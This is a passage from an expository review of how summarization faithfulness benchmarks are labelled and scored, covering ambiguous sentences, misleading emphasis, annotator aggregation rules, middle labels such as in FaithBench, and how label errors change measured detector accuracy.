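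The correction scores each summary 0.778 if the vote was "framed" and 0.163 if it was not. Every system's score therefore falls between 16.3% and 77.8%, which makes the differences between systems look smaller than they are in the votes. Most of the models are also several years old. Framing is not always unfaithful, since a summary that calls something a scandal is keeping to its source if the article uses that word.

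Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how selection affects a reader's decisions. They took 300 sections of quarterly filings in which large American companies discuss their results, and had GPT-5.4-mini compress each to about 4% of its length. Two other models read either the full section or the summary and judged the company's prospects as good, neutral or bad. The judgement from the summary differed from the judgement from the full section in 31.5% of cases. Some of that is noise, since the models' judgements also changed in 7.0% of cases when they read the full text again.

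The summaries tended to keep the main results and drop the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. This context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed a judgement, the original judgement returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts. A prompt that asked for caveats and comparisons cut the rate of changed judgements to 21.2% without making the summaries longer.

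The readers in this experiment were models, and human investors might react differently. Some summaries may have contained errors. But adding context changed the judgements even though the rest of the summary stayed the same, so omission must account for part of the effect.

### Sentences with two readings

In 2017 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, said at an election rally that Europe could no longer completely depend on others. A summary placed her remark "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The phrase has two possible structures:

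- after [Trump's comments on climate change] and [Brexit]
- after Trump's comments on [climate change and Brexit]

In the first reading, Merkel was responding to Trump's comments on the climate and to Brexit itself. In the second, she was responding to Trump's comments on both. The article mentions Trump's position on the climate and treats Brexit as a separate matter, so Koupaee and colleagues consider the first reading faithful and the second unfaithful.

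Ding and colleagues found a similar problem in a summary about the chemical plant that exploded in 2013. The summary states that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article reports that protests in 2007 led the local government to move the plant, but gives no date for the move. The article supports the sentence if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but if the phrase refers to the relocation, the date is made up.

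Annotators who disagree about these sentences may agree completely about the facts. They can resolve the disagreement by writing out each reading and labelling it separately. Under a strict convention, the sentence passes only if the source entails both readings, while under a lenient one it passes if the source entails either. A writer can also avoid the dispute with a small change, such as "after protests in 2007, the government moved the plant".

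The source can be ambiguous too. An article about a Russian jet reported that Turkey insisted the jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary changed this to "Syrian airspace". Ding and colleagues labelled the summary sentence Ambiguous because "its" might refer to either country. That label seems too lenient, since we would expect Turkey to warn aircraft away from its own airspace. All the annotators for Bao and colleagues' earlier benchmark had rejected the sentence.

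A rule about ambiguity has to specify how plausible a second reading must be to count. Koupaee and colleagues tell annotators to ignore extremely implausible readings. Their example is a sentence about a mayor who commended workers "who built the library and implemented the recycling program". Grammatically, this could mean that the mayor implemented the program, but no sensible reader would take it that way.

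### How often summaries are ambiguous

Koupaee and colleagues had professional linguists read 770 sentences from meeting summaries and mark the ambiguous ones. The linguists chose among 16 types of ambiguity and explained each choice. Two experts then reviewed the answers and made the final decision, counting 131 sentences (17%) as ambiguous.

| Category | Share of the 131 sentences | Most common types, with number of labels |
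|---|---|---|
| Context | 34% | Separate topics merged (28), context lost (14) |
| Implicit reasoning | 29% | Common-sense inference (30), deduction (29) |
| Meaning | 29% | Word with two meanings (11), vagueness (8) |
| Other | 7% | Various (10) |

The counts by type add up to 155 rather than 131, with most of the excess in implicit reasoning, so the shares are approximate.

Kappa was about 0.40 before the experts' review and 0.73 after it. The lower figure better shows how much two linguists agree when they work alone, because the experts had seen both sets of answers when they decided. Two other linguists might well have marked different sentences.

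In VeriGray, fewer than 1% of sentences are Ambiguous. The two studies seem to disagree sharply because they counted different things. In VeriGray, a sentence is Ambiguous only if its possible readings would receive different labels. Koupaee and colleagues define ambiguity similarly, but they asked annotators to identify anything in a sentence that made it hard to check against the source.

The instructions also count some sentences with only one clear meaning as ambiguous. In one example, the source describes a street festival on February 2 and 3, and the summary says that some streets will be closed on those days. The instructions treat this as ambiguous because the source doesn't mention closures, so a checker has to deduce them. A VeriGray annotator would label the sentence Implicitly-Supported, or Fabricated if they thought a street festival might not close any streets.

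Only two of the 16 types closely match VeriGray's definition: sentences with two grammatical structures, like the one about Merkel, and words with two meanings. Together they account for 16 labels, or about 2% of the 770 sentences. The remaining difference between 2% and under 1% depends on a few dozen sentences and could easily come from the texts or the linguists' training. Ambiguity in the narrow sense seems to be rare in both datasets.

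The 17% isn't a rate of disputed cases either. In one of the instructions' examples of merged topics, a council approved more money for libraries and postponed a decision on longer park hours. The summary says that the council approved longer library hours. No reading of the source supports this, so the sentence is wrong, even though the instructions call it ambiguous. Merged topics received 28 labels, and if some of those sentences were equally wrong, a benchmark that excluded them would discard real errors.

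### Whether misleading emphasis is unfaithful

The main argument for counting misleading emphasis as unfaithful is that people read a summary in place of its source. The same argument favours accepting common inferences. A patient who reads only about cannabis and depression has learned something false about the medical evidence, even though every sentence was true. Readers may also be less alert to misleading emphasis than to false statements. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* notes that they judge selective facts much less harshly than outright falsehoods.

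Every summary is selective, and nobody has defined a neutral selection to compare a misleading one against. Professional journalists framed about half of the political stories in Pastorino and Moosavi's data. Changing the order of the facts can't be a fault in itself, since Liu and colleagues found that human writers do it more than language models do, and annotators rated the human summaries as more faithful. A summary 4% as long as the original has to drop most of the caveats, and investors may disagree about which ones matter.

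Counting misleading emphasis as an error is also difficult in practice, because an annotator can point to a wrong date but may have nothing specific to show a colleague when the emphasis seems wrong. Koupaee and colleagues avoid this problem by instructing their detector to value accuracy over completeness and to pass a summary if its individual facts are correct. But their paper also lists lost context as a source of ambiguity, so the detector and the annotators followed slightly different rules.

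A workable compromise is to call emphasis unfaithful only if the annotator can state a false belief that readers would form and point to a passage that contradicts it. The summary about cannabis and depression would fail this test, because readers would conclude that medical cannabis has little evidence behind it, while the article reports good evidence for several uses. "Ministers miss new bridge" would pass, because although it gives the ministers' absence more weight than the Lyon article does, nothing in the article contradicts it. Annotators could still disagree, since they would have to guess what typical readers would conclude.

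Emphasis that passes this test can be scored separately. Pastorino and Moosavi treat framing and factual accuracy as separate qualities of a summary. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) similarly checks short news previews against the full story for misleading omissions. It excludes simple announcements, where an omission could hardly change the meaning.

A separate label helps only if judges use it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied a fact-checking dataset with a label for claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. One such claim is that face masks cause a lack of oxygen, which the evidence refutes for healthy people but qualifies for people with lung disease who wear tight-fitting masks for a long time. On 150 claims with this label, four language models answered that the evidence supported or refuted the claim in 21% to 48% of cases, although their instructions explained the label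 and gave three examples. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence was mixed, two of the models recognized the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

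## How separate judgements become one label

Annotators can use separate labels for outside knowledge, cherry-picked evidence or misleading emphasis, but most benchmarks end up with a single label per summary, faithful or unfaithful. Somebody therefore has to decide how to label a summary when annotators disagree, when it mixes faithful and unfaithful sentences, and when a sentence's label falls between the two. Each decision can change the final label even if every annotator's judgement stays the same.

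### Combining annotators

*TRUE* uses different rules for two of the datasets it converted. In SummEval, three experts rated the consistency of each summary from 1 to 5, and a summary passes only if all three gave it a 5. In QAGS, three annotators accepted or rejected each sentence, and a sentence passes if at least two accepted it. The QAGS annotators were Mechanical Turk workers, according to *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (2021), although *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as experts.

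Suppose three annotators each independently accept a borderline item with probability p. All three accept it with probability p³, and at least two accept it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| Chance that one annotator accepts | All three accept | At least two accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 50% |

Requiring all three annotators to pass a summary catches more errors than a majority vote but also fails more sound summaries. If each annotator notices a subtle error 60% of the time, at least one will notice it 94% of the time, and a majority 65% of the time. But if each annotator wrongly rejects one sound summary in 20, the unanimity rule fails 14% of sound summaries and the majority rule fewer than 1%. Under unanimity, the strictest annotator's convention also decides the label in disputed cases. The SummEval rule is stricter still because it counts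 a 4 as a failure, so an expert who takes off one point for loose wording has the same effect as one who gives a 1 for an invented fact.

The two rules differ less if the annotators' judgements are correlated. Three annotators who always agreed would produce the same labels under both rules. SummEval's experts agreed fairly well by their second round, so the 73% is probably too low for them.

The rule alone doesn't determine how many summaries pass. SummEval has a stricter rule than QAGS, yet 81.6% of its summaries count as consistent, compared with about 48% in QAGS. Only 10.2% of the BBC summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues pass, although they needed only a majority of three annotators. The datasets also differ in their articles, the models that wrote the summaries, and the instructions annotators received.

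When annotators judge each sentence separately, the order of the steps also matters. Suppose three annotators each object to a different sentence.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Annotator B | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Annotator C | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Majority | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |

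For the FRANK dataset, *TRUE* takes the majority vote on each sentence and passes a summary if all its sentences pass. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) report in *Averaging Bias* that *SummaC* passes a FRANK summary only if most annotators found no error in it. If three annotators each reject a different sentence, the summary passes under *TRUE*'s rule but fails under *SummaC*'s, because all three found an error. Any summary that fails *TRUE*'s rule also fails *SummaC*'s, since two annotators who reject the same sentence have both found an error in the summary. If a summary has five sentences and each of three annotators independently accepts each sentence with probability 0.9, it passes 87% of the time under *TRUE*'s rule and 63% of the time under *SummaC*'s.

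A later review can change the labels again. Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported content in SummEval and in the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS. The two models and the existing label did not all agree in 41 cases from QAGS and 242 from SummEval. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 QAGS cases and 100 of the SummEval cases. If they still disagreed after a discussion, they took a majority of five votes: their own two, the two models' and the original label. The share of unfaithful summaries rose from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS and from 18.4% to an estimated 20.5% in SummEval.

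Some of these changes probably corrected oversights. But the reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding and used their own definitions of hallucination, so they may also have applied a stricter convention than the original annotators. Giving the models two of the five votes is also a problem if the new labels are used to measure those models' accuracy.

### Combining sentences

The usual rule for combining sentence judgements is conjunctive, meaning that a summary is faithful only if every sentence in it is. If a faithful sentence scores 1 and an unfaithful one scores 0, the summary's label is its lowest sentence score. The rule suits people who want to rely on a summary without checking it, because one false sentence can mislead them even if the others are accurate.

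The conjunctive rule makes error rates much higher for summaries than for sentences. In VeriGray, the benchmark by Ding and colleagues, the average summary has about five sentences. Of GPT-5's sentences, 6% were unfaithful and another 16% were unsure, meaning Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. If q is the share of sentences that fail, and sentences fail independently, then

P(a five-sentence summary is unfaithful) = 1 − (1 − q)⁵

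Counting the unsure sentences as failures instead of passes raises q from 0.06 to 0.22 and the share of unfaithful summaries from 27% to 71%. The choice affects 16% of sentences but changes the label of 44% of summaries.

Independence is a reasonable assumption because Ding and colleagues found that whether a sentence is unfaithful depends only weakly on whether earlier sentences in the same summary are. If the failing sentences were instead concentrated in as few summaries as possible, the two figures would be 6% and 22%. The average of five sentences per summary covers all the models in VeriGray, so GPT-5's own summaries may be longer or shorter.

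Under this rule, longer summaries are much more likely to fail. If 6% of sentences were unfaithful, 12% of two-sentence summaries would fail, compared with 60% of 15-sentence summaries. Fifteen sentences is a typical length for summaries of government reports in one of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. A model could therefore improve its summary-level score just by writing less. Comparing sentence-level rates avoids this, although it gives a long summary with one error a better score than a short summary with one error.

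### Whether annotators follow the conjunctive rule

In many benchmarks, annotators give each summary one label instead of labelling its sentences individually. Users of these benchmarks assume that a single bad sentence was enough for an annotator to reject a summary. Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators instead accept a summary if most of it is right, a tendency they call averaging bias. If one of three sentences is wrong, the minimum sentence score is 0 but the mean is 0.67, and an annotator who goes by overall impression might pass the summary.

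To test this, the researchers had each of five open language models judge every sentence in four benchmarks as faithful or unfaithful. For each summary, they calculated the minimum and the mean of these judgements, then measured how strongly each correlated with the benchmark's label. If annotators follow the conjunctive rule and the judges are accurate enough, the minimum should correlate better. The table gives the correlation for the minimum first and the mean second.

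| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

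The mean did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. On the last two, most of the differences are small compared with the margins of error of 0.06 to 0.10. Small differences don't rule out averaging, however, because in a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the two correlations differed by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from annotators who averaged.

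Judges' mistakes can produce the same pattern, because one false alarm turns the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean only slightly. Suppose every summary has four sentences, 90% of sentences are faithful, and annotators apply the conjunctive rule perfectly. A judge that catches every bad sentence but also rejects 15% of the good ones would misjudge 13.5% of sentences. The annotators' labels would then correlate slightly more with the mean of the judge's verdicts (0.55) than with the minimum (0.52).

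Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and calculated how often a judge could be wrong before strict annotators would produce such a result. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On the other two benchmarks, any judge better than a coin toss was good enough. They labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries by hand and found that the judges' error rates ranged from 10% to 29%, each below the limit for its benchmark.

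That check is weaker than it sounds. The paper reports that the confidence intervals for the error rates also lie below the limits, but in its detailed figures the upper end of the interval is above 17.5% for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN, and above the limit for three on AggreFact-Other. The calculation also assumes that a judge is as likely to reject a good sentence as to pass a bad one. The judges were prompted to be conservative and reject a sentence "when in doubt", which probably made them reject good sentences more often.

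The two benchmarks with the clearest results have further problems. HaluEval labels news summaries from CNN/DailyMail as faithful by assumption and pairs each one with a false counterpart written by ChatGPT, so none of its labels come from annotators. Its results may show that some of the original summaries contain unsupported material, but they can't show how people judge summaries.

AggreFact-Other has human labels, but more than half of its texts are answers to experts' questions rather than summaries. When the researchers checked its sentences by hand, they set aside 54% as unclear or fragments, which left only 28 for measuring the judges' accuracy. For two of the five judges, the labels correlated better with the maximum than with the mean. Under the maximum, a text passes if any one of its sentences is good. Annotators are unlikely to use that rule, so a more natural explanation is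 that these judges rejected too many good sentences.

The manual review gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five judges had rejected a sentence, and reviewed up to 25 from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries that were suspicious | Rejected sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
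| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The review confirms that some summaries labelled faithful contain errors. One from SummEval said Barcelona were six points clear, when the article said the manager was six games away from winning the title. Another ended with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. The review found few such summaries on AggreFact-CNN, but it could find only errors that all five judges had caught.

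A hidden error doesn't prove that anyone averaged, because an annotator who meant to reject every summary with an error but overlooked the Barcelona sentence would have given the same label. The Manchester United line comes from a dataset in which annotators marked individual words and phrases, and a summary failed if it contained any marked error. Nobody scored that summary on overall impression, so a better explanation for its label is that the annotators overlooked the line or didn't think an advertisement needed marking.

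Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment within sentences. They used a language model to split each of more than 10,000 human-labelled sentences from two benchmarks, TofuEval and MSumBench, into about five claims. For every judge, the mean of the claims' scores correlated better with the sentence's label than the minimum did, by 0.11 to 0.16 on TofuEval and 0.03 to 0.10 on MSumBench. But when they reviewed ten suspicious sentences from each benchmark, they confirmed only four errors in TofuEval and five in MSumBench.

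Different conventions may explain part of this result. The instructions for MSumBench, in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), let a sentence replace broad terms with more specific ones and draw "reasonable implications", if the original meaning supports them. The judges had to reject unsupported inferences and anything doubtful. In one confirmed error, a summary called a disease rare when the source didn't mention how common it was. A lenient annotator might have noticed the word and accepted it.

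The study gives good reason to doubt that every "faithful" label means every sentence is faithful. To find out whether annotators average their judgements of individual sentences, researchers would need the same people to label a whole summary and later each of its sentences. If someone accepted the summary but rejected one of its sentences, the finding wouldn't depend on the judges' accuracy.

### Where the middle categories go

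Some annotation schemes have labels between faithful and unfaithful, and benchmarks handle them differently. In TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers about long documents, Chen and colleagues count "Supplementary" sentences as faithful and "Not Mentioned" ones as unfaithful. AggreFact counts partially supported sentences as unfaithful. Ding and colleagues exclude sentences marked unsure from the main accuracy test.

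FaithBench, a benchmark by Bao and colleagues, lets us compare several of these choices on the same summaries. It contains summaries by ten models that were current in 2024. The passages came from a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara, and some had been written to trick models, for example by describing two people with the same profession. To find summaries that were hard to check, Bao and colleagues ran five popular detectors and kept a passage only if the detectors disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries. After they removed passages that were noisy or needed specialist knowledge of sport, 66 passages and 660 summaries remained.

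Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspicious phrases. At least two of them read each summary, and they chose from these labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Consistent | No hallucination |
| Benign | A clear hallucination, but one that a reader would accept because knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it |
| Questionable | Not clearly a hallucination, so people may classify it differently |
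| Unwanted | A clear hallucination that is not benign |

Each summary received the worst label given to any phrase in it, as ranked in the table. This extends the conjunctive rule to four labels. A summary with nine supported statements and one benign addition counts as benign, and a summary with even one unwanted phrase counts as unwanted.

The annotators worked alone at first, and their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. They then discussed their differences, although Bao and colleagues encouraged them to keep their original answer if they were confident in it. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted labels alone. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries were grouped with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third group. Alpha can change with the number and size of the groups, but we would expect this pattern if people disagree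 most about the middle labels. Leaving those cases out can therefore raise a benchmark's reported agreement without making its annotators any more consistent.

Bao and colleagues calculated each model's hallucination rate in three ways, first counting only unwanted summaries, then adding questionable ones, and finally adding benign ones. The table's last column, calculated from their figures, excludes questionable and benign summaries and gives the unwanted share of the rest. Numbers in brackets are ranks, with 1 for the lowest rate.

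| Model | Unwanted | Plus questionable | Plus benign | Middle labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1) | 52% (1) | 66% (2) | 53% (1) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% (2) | 54% (2) | 62% (1) | 54% (2) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% (3) | 56% (3) | 67% (4) | 59% (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4) | 62% (5) | 84% (7) | 75% (6) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% (5) | 59% (4) | 66% (2) | 60% (4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% (6) | 70% (6) | 80% (6) | 73% (5) |
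| Phi-3-mini | 64% (7) | 74% (7) | 79% (5) | 75% (6) |
| Mistral-7B | 69% (8) | 79% (9) | 85% (9) | 82% (9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% (9) | 75% (8) | 84% (7) | 81% (8) |
| Command-R | 74% (10) | 84% (10) | 93% (10) | 92% (10) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fourth to seventh when benign additions counted against it, because a benign addition was the worst problem in 21% of its summaries. It did slightly better than Gemini 1.5 Flash under the most lenient count but 18 percentage points worse under the strictest. Someone choosing between these two models would need to know whether adding accurate background is acceptable. Command-R ranked last under every rule.

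Removing the middle labels worsens Claude's result almost as much as counting them as errors does. The lenient count treats the removed summaries as faithful, so without them, unfaithful summaries make up a larger share of the total. The same thing happens in the GPT-5 calculation. If 27% of five-sentence summaries contain an unfaithful sentence and another 44% contain an unsure sentence but no unfaithful one, removing the second group raises the unfaithful share to 48%. Removing only the unsure sentences and keeping the rest of each summary would leave the rate at 27%.

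Small differences in the table mean little. The percentages are consistent with 61 summaries per model, so one summary changes a model's result by about 1.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o's 39% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Under the strictest count, GPT-3.5-Turbo takes first place from GPT-4o by two summaries. Claude's 21%, or 13 summaries, is a more substantial difference.

The rates are also much higher than these models would have on ordinary passages, because Bao and colleagues chose difficult ones. VeriGray reuses many of FaithBench's summaries, but Ding and colleagues labelled only 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sentences unfaithful. If each summary had five sentences, about 14% of summaries would be unfaithful, compared with 49% in FaithBench. VeriGray leaves out passages that are short relative to their summaries, which may explain some of the difference, but the two teams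 also used different definitions.

Ding and colleagues argue that FaithBench defines its middle labels too vaguely. In one example, an article reports that golfers made five holes-in-one in a day, equalling a record from 2002, and that Camilo Villegas made two of them. A summary says that Villegas tied the record "by scoring two holes-in-one". Of four annotators, one marked this benign and two marked it questionable. Ding and colleagues labelled it Fabricated, because the record was for all five holes-in-one. The article better supports their reading, so in this case annotators used the middle labels for an ordinary mistake.

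### Why detectors scored near 50%

Bao and colleagues also tested 12 detectors on FaithBench, counting unwanted and questionable summaries as unfaithful and benign ones as faithful. Balanced accuracy ranged from 44.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 57.7% for GPT-4-Turbo. The best macro F1 score was 54.9%, for a version of MiniCheck.

Some detectors had a balanced accuracy near 50% because they gave almost every summary the same label. A detector that labelled every summary faithful would have a balanced accuracy of 50% and, because about two thirds of the summaries were unfaithful under this grouping, a macro F1 score of about 25%. The entailment-based detector True-NLI scored 50.6% and 28.2%, which suggests that it labelled nearly all the summaries faithful.

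How Bao and colleagues chose the summaries also lowers the scores. When two detectors disagree about whether a summary is faithful, exactly one of them is right. On a test made up only of such disagreements, their average accuracy has to be 50%, even if each is right 95% of the time on ordinary summaries. FaithBench is less extreme, because it used five detectors and kept some summaries on which they agreed, but the selection still favours summaries that at least one of the five got wrong. Detectors not used in the selection, such as MiniCheck, scored about as badly, perhaps because they make similar mistakes. The scores are useful for comparing detectors on hard cases, but they don't measure how reliable a detector is in everyday use.

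Hard cases are also more likely to have wrong labels. *TRUE* rechecked examples that its three best detectors had misclassified. The label was wrong in 35 of the 80 examples that all three had misclassified and 27 of the 100 that one or two had misclassified, compared with 10 of 100 examples chosen at random. FaithBench's labels may be more accurate because its annotators were specialists who discussed their disagreements. But if a label is too lenient, a detector that correctly flags the mistake can still be scored as wrong, as with Villegas's record.

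## How labelling rules change measured detection accuracy

A detector can score lower without making a mistake, either because a label is wrong or because the annotators followed a different convention from the detector's. These causes affect the score differently, as two short formulas show.

### Random label errors

Suppose a detector is right about a share a of summaries, and annotators have mislabelled a share e of them at random. With only two labels, the detector matches the annotators when both are right and also when both are wrong, so

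measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a detector's true accuracy a is 95% and the label error rate e is 10%, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. Even a perfect detector would score only 90%. A ten-point difference in true accuracy between two detectors shrinks to eight points, but the better one still scores higher, unless the test is small and chance reverses the order.

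Labelling errors can lower a detector's measured balanced accuracy by much more than the error rate. Suppose 10 of 100 summaries are unfaithful and annotators mislabel 10% of each kind, so they label one unfaithful summary faithful and nine faithful ones unfaithful. A perfect detector then flags only nine of the 18 summaries labelled unfaithful, for a recall of 50%. It passes 81 of the 82 labelled faithful, for a specificity of about 99%, so its balanced accuracy is about 74%.

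Chen and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels using TRIVIA+, their benchmark of answers about long documents. When they flipped 15% of the labels at random, the measured accuracy of a language model acting as judge fell from 74.9% to 66.4%. The formula predicts 67.4%, and its predictions were also within about a point for the same judge with two other prompts. Two other detectors lost 12 and 18 points instead of the predicted seven or eight. The researchers had set those detectors' cut-off scores to maximize F1, and the flipped labels may have led to worse cut-offs.

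The formula fails when the judge and the labels share mistakes. Chen and colleagues also tried labels written by a language model, which were right only 74.9% of the time. A judge with a true accuracy of 73.8% scored 93.0% against these labels. It would have scored about 62% if its mistakes had been unrelated to those in the labels. The score was presumably higher because the labels came from a very similar judge, and the two usually made the same mistakes.

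Human labelling mistakes had an intermediate effect on measured accuracy. When the researchers replaced 15% of the labels with those of dissenting annotators, the first judge scored 71% to 72%, a smaller drop than random errors caused. The researchers suggest that annotators dissent mostly on hard items, which detectors also get wrong.

### Disputed cases

Now suppose every label is defensible but a share g of the summaries are disputed cases. If c is the detector's accuracy on the clear cases, and q is how often it gives the label the benchmark chose for the disputed ones, then

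measured accuracy = (1 − g)c + gq

With g at 10% and c at 95%, the score can be anything from 85.5% to 95.5%, depending on q. A detector that always rejects sentences like "The mayor of the French city opened the bridge" would score near the top of that range on a strict benchmark and near the bottom on a lenient one, even if its verdicts were identical on both.

Adding annotators can reduce the effect of random mistakes, but not of a convention they all share. Disputed cases can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. If 10% of cases are disputed, a detector that is right on 95% of clear cases and matches the benchmark on 20% of disputed ones scores 87.5%, while one that gets 92% and 90% scores 91.8%. On the clear cases alone, the first detector scores higher.

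An experiment by Koupaee and colleagues suggests that detectors don't just guess on disputed cases. If they did, q would be about 50% everywhere, and those cases would act like noise. For each sentence, the researchers collected 41 judgments of faithfulness from Llama 3 70B and counted a nearly even split as a sign of ambiguity. This method identified ambiguous sentences with a balanced accuracy of 52.0%, so nearly even splits were only four percentage points more common on ambiguous sentences than on the others.

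Detectors can also score similarly while applying different rules. In *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo averaged 76.2% balanced accuracy over 14 datasets, and Bespoke-MiniCheck, a smaller model trained to check claims, averaged 77.4%. On five of those datasets, the two detectors agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

Independent mistakes could also produce that low overlap, so it doesn't prove that the detectors' rules differ. If a fifth of claims are unsupported, and two detectors with independent mistakes each catch 70% of them and wrongly flag 15% of the rest, each has a balanced accuracy of 77.5%, but their overlap is only 29%. Results on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, are better evidence of different rules. GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck's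 figures were nearly the reverse. Their balanced accuracy was the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was more lenient.

### Cleaning up existing benchmarks

In 2025, Seo and colleagues found wrong labels and ambiguous items in 14 benchmarks. They had four language models judge 1,749 items from these benchmarks and explain their verdicts. If a verdict contradicted the label, another model checked whether the explanation was complete, coherent and sound. Two of the researchers then examined the reasoning for each of the 344 remaining items and found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous items and 68 mistakes by the models.

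The researchers corrected the 117 labels and set the ambiguous items aside as GrayFacts. They called the remaining 1,590 items ClearFacts. The table gives macro F1 scores for some of the detectors, with each one's rank out of nine in brackets. The GrayFacts scores use the original benchmarks' labels.

| Detector | All items, original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
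| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

OpenAI's o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4 on GrayFacts, where random guessing would score about 40. It accepted 136 of the 159 items, and a score that low is possible only if at least 120 of the items were labelled "unfaithful". Most of the disagreements were therefore cases where o1 accepted a statement that was labelled unfaithful in the benchmarks.

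The way Seo and colleagues chose the items also lowered this score. They included an item in GrayFacts only if at least one of the four models had contradicted its label. They left those four models out of the ranking, but two of them, GPT-4o and o3-mini, come from the same company as o1 and may make similar judgements.

Removing the ambiguous items and correcting the labels seem to have contributed about equally to o1's 12.7-point gain. Macro F1 is close to plain accuracy here because the two labels were about equally common. If o1 agreed with nine in ten of the corrected labels, each step added roughly six points.

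MiniCheck gained only 7.8 points and fell from second place to fifth. It had accepted 56% of the GrayFacts items, far fewer than o1, so it had matched more of the benchmarks' labels and lost that advantage when those items were removed. Its developers had also assembled 11 of the 14 benchmarks, and their idea of what counts as support may have been similar to the one behind the labels.

Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16% rate of wrong or ambiguous items to the original benchmarks. They had already used a language model to discard about 42% of the candidate statements, including ones with an unexplained "this", so the original share of unclear statements was probably higher.

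In 2026 Atasoy and colleagues re-examined the labels in QAGS and SummEval, two sets of news summaries. After their review, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on QAGS rose from 87.66% to 96.17%, and that of GPT-5 Mini from 85.96% to 90.21%. On SummEval the two models gained an estimated 3.8 and 2.3 points, assuming that the 142 disputed labels nobody reviewed would have changed in the same proportions as the 100 the researchers reviewed.

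Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had earlier examined four datasets from the TRUE collection in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* They took 160 examples from each and combined the verdicts of four language models, including GPT-4, under four prompts. Two of the researchers then judged every example where the combined verdict disagreed with the dataset's label, without seeing either one.

| Dataset | Ensemble disagreed with label | Label judged wrong | Ensemble accuracy, old to new labels |
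|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (news summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 60.6% → 77.5% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 65.6% → 86.9% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 82.5% → 90.6% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 77.5% → 83.8% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In BEGIN, annotators had wrongly rejected the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016", although the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee that year. Across the four datasets, the researchers upheld the original label in 98 of the 182 cases where the ensemble of models disagreed with it. They sided with the ensemble more often when it was confident, and in over two thirds of cases when its confidence was above 95%.

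### Testing the gains

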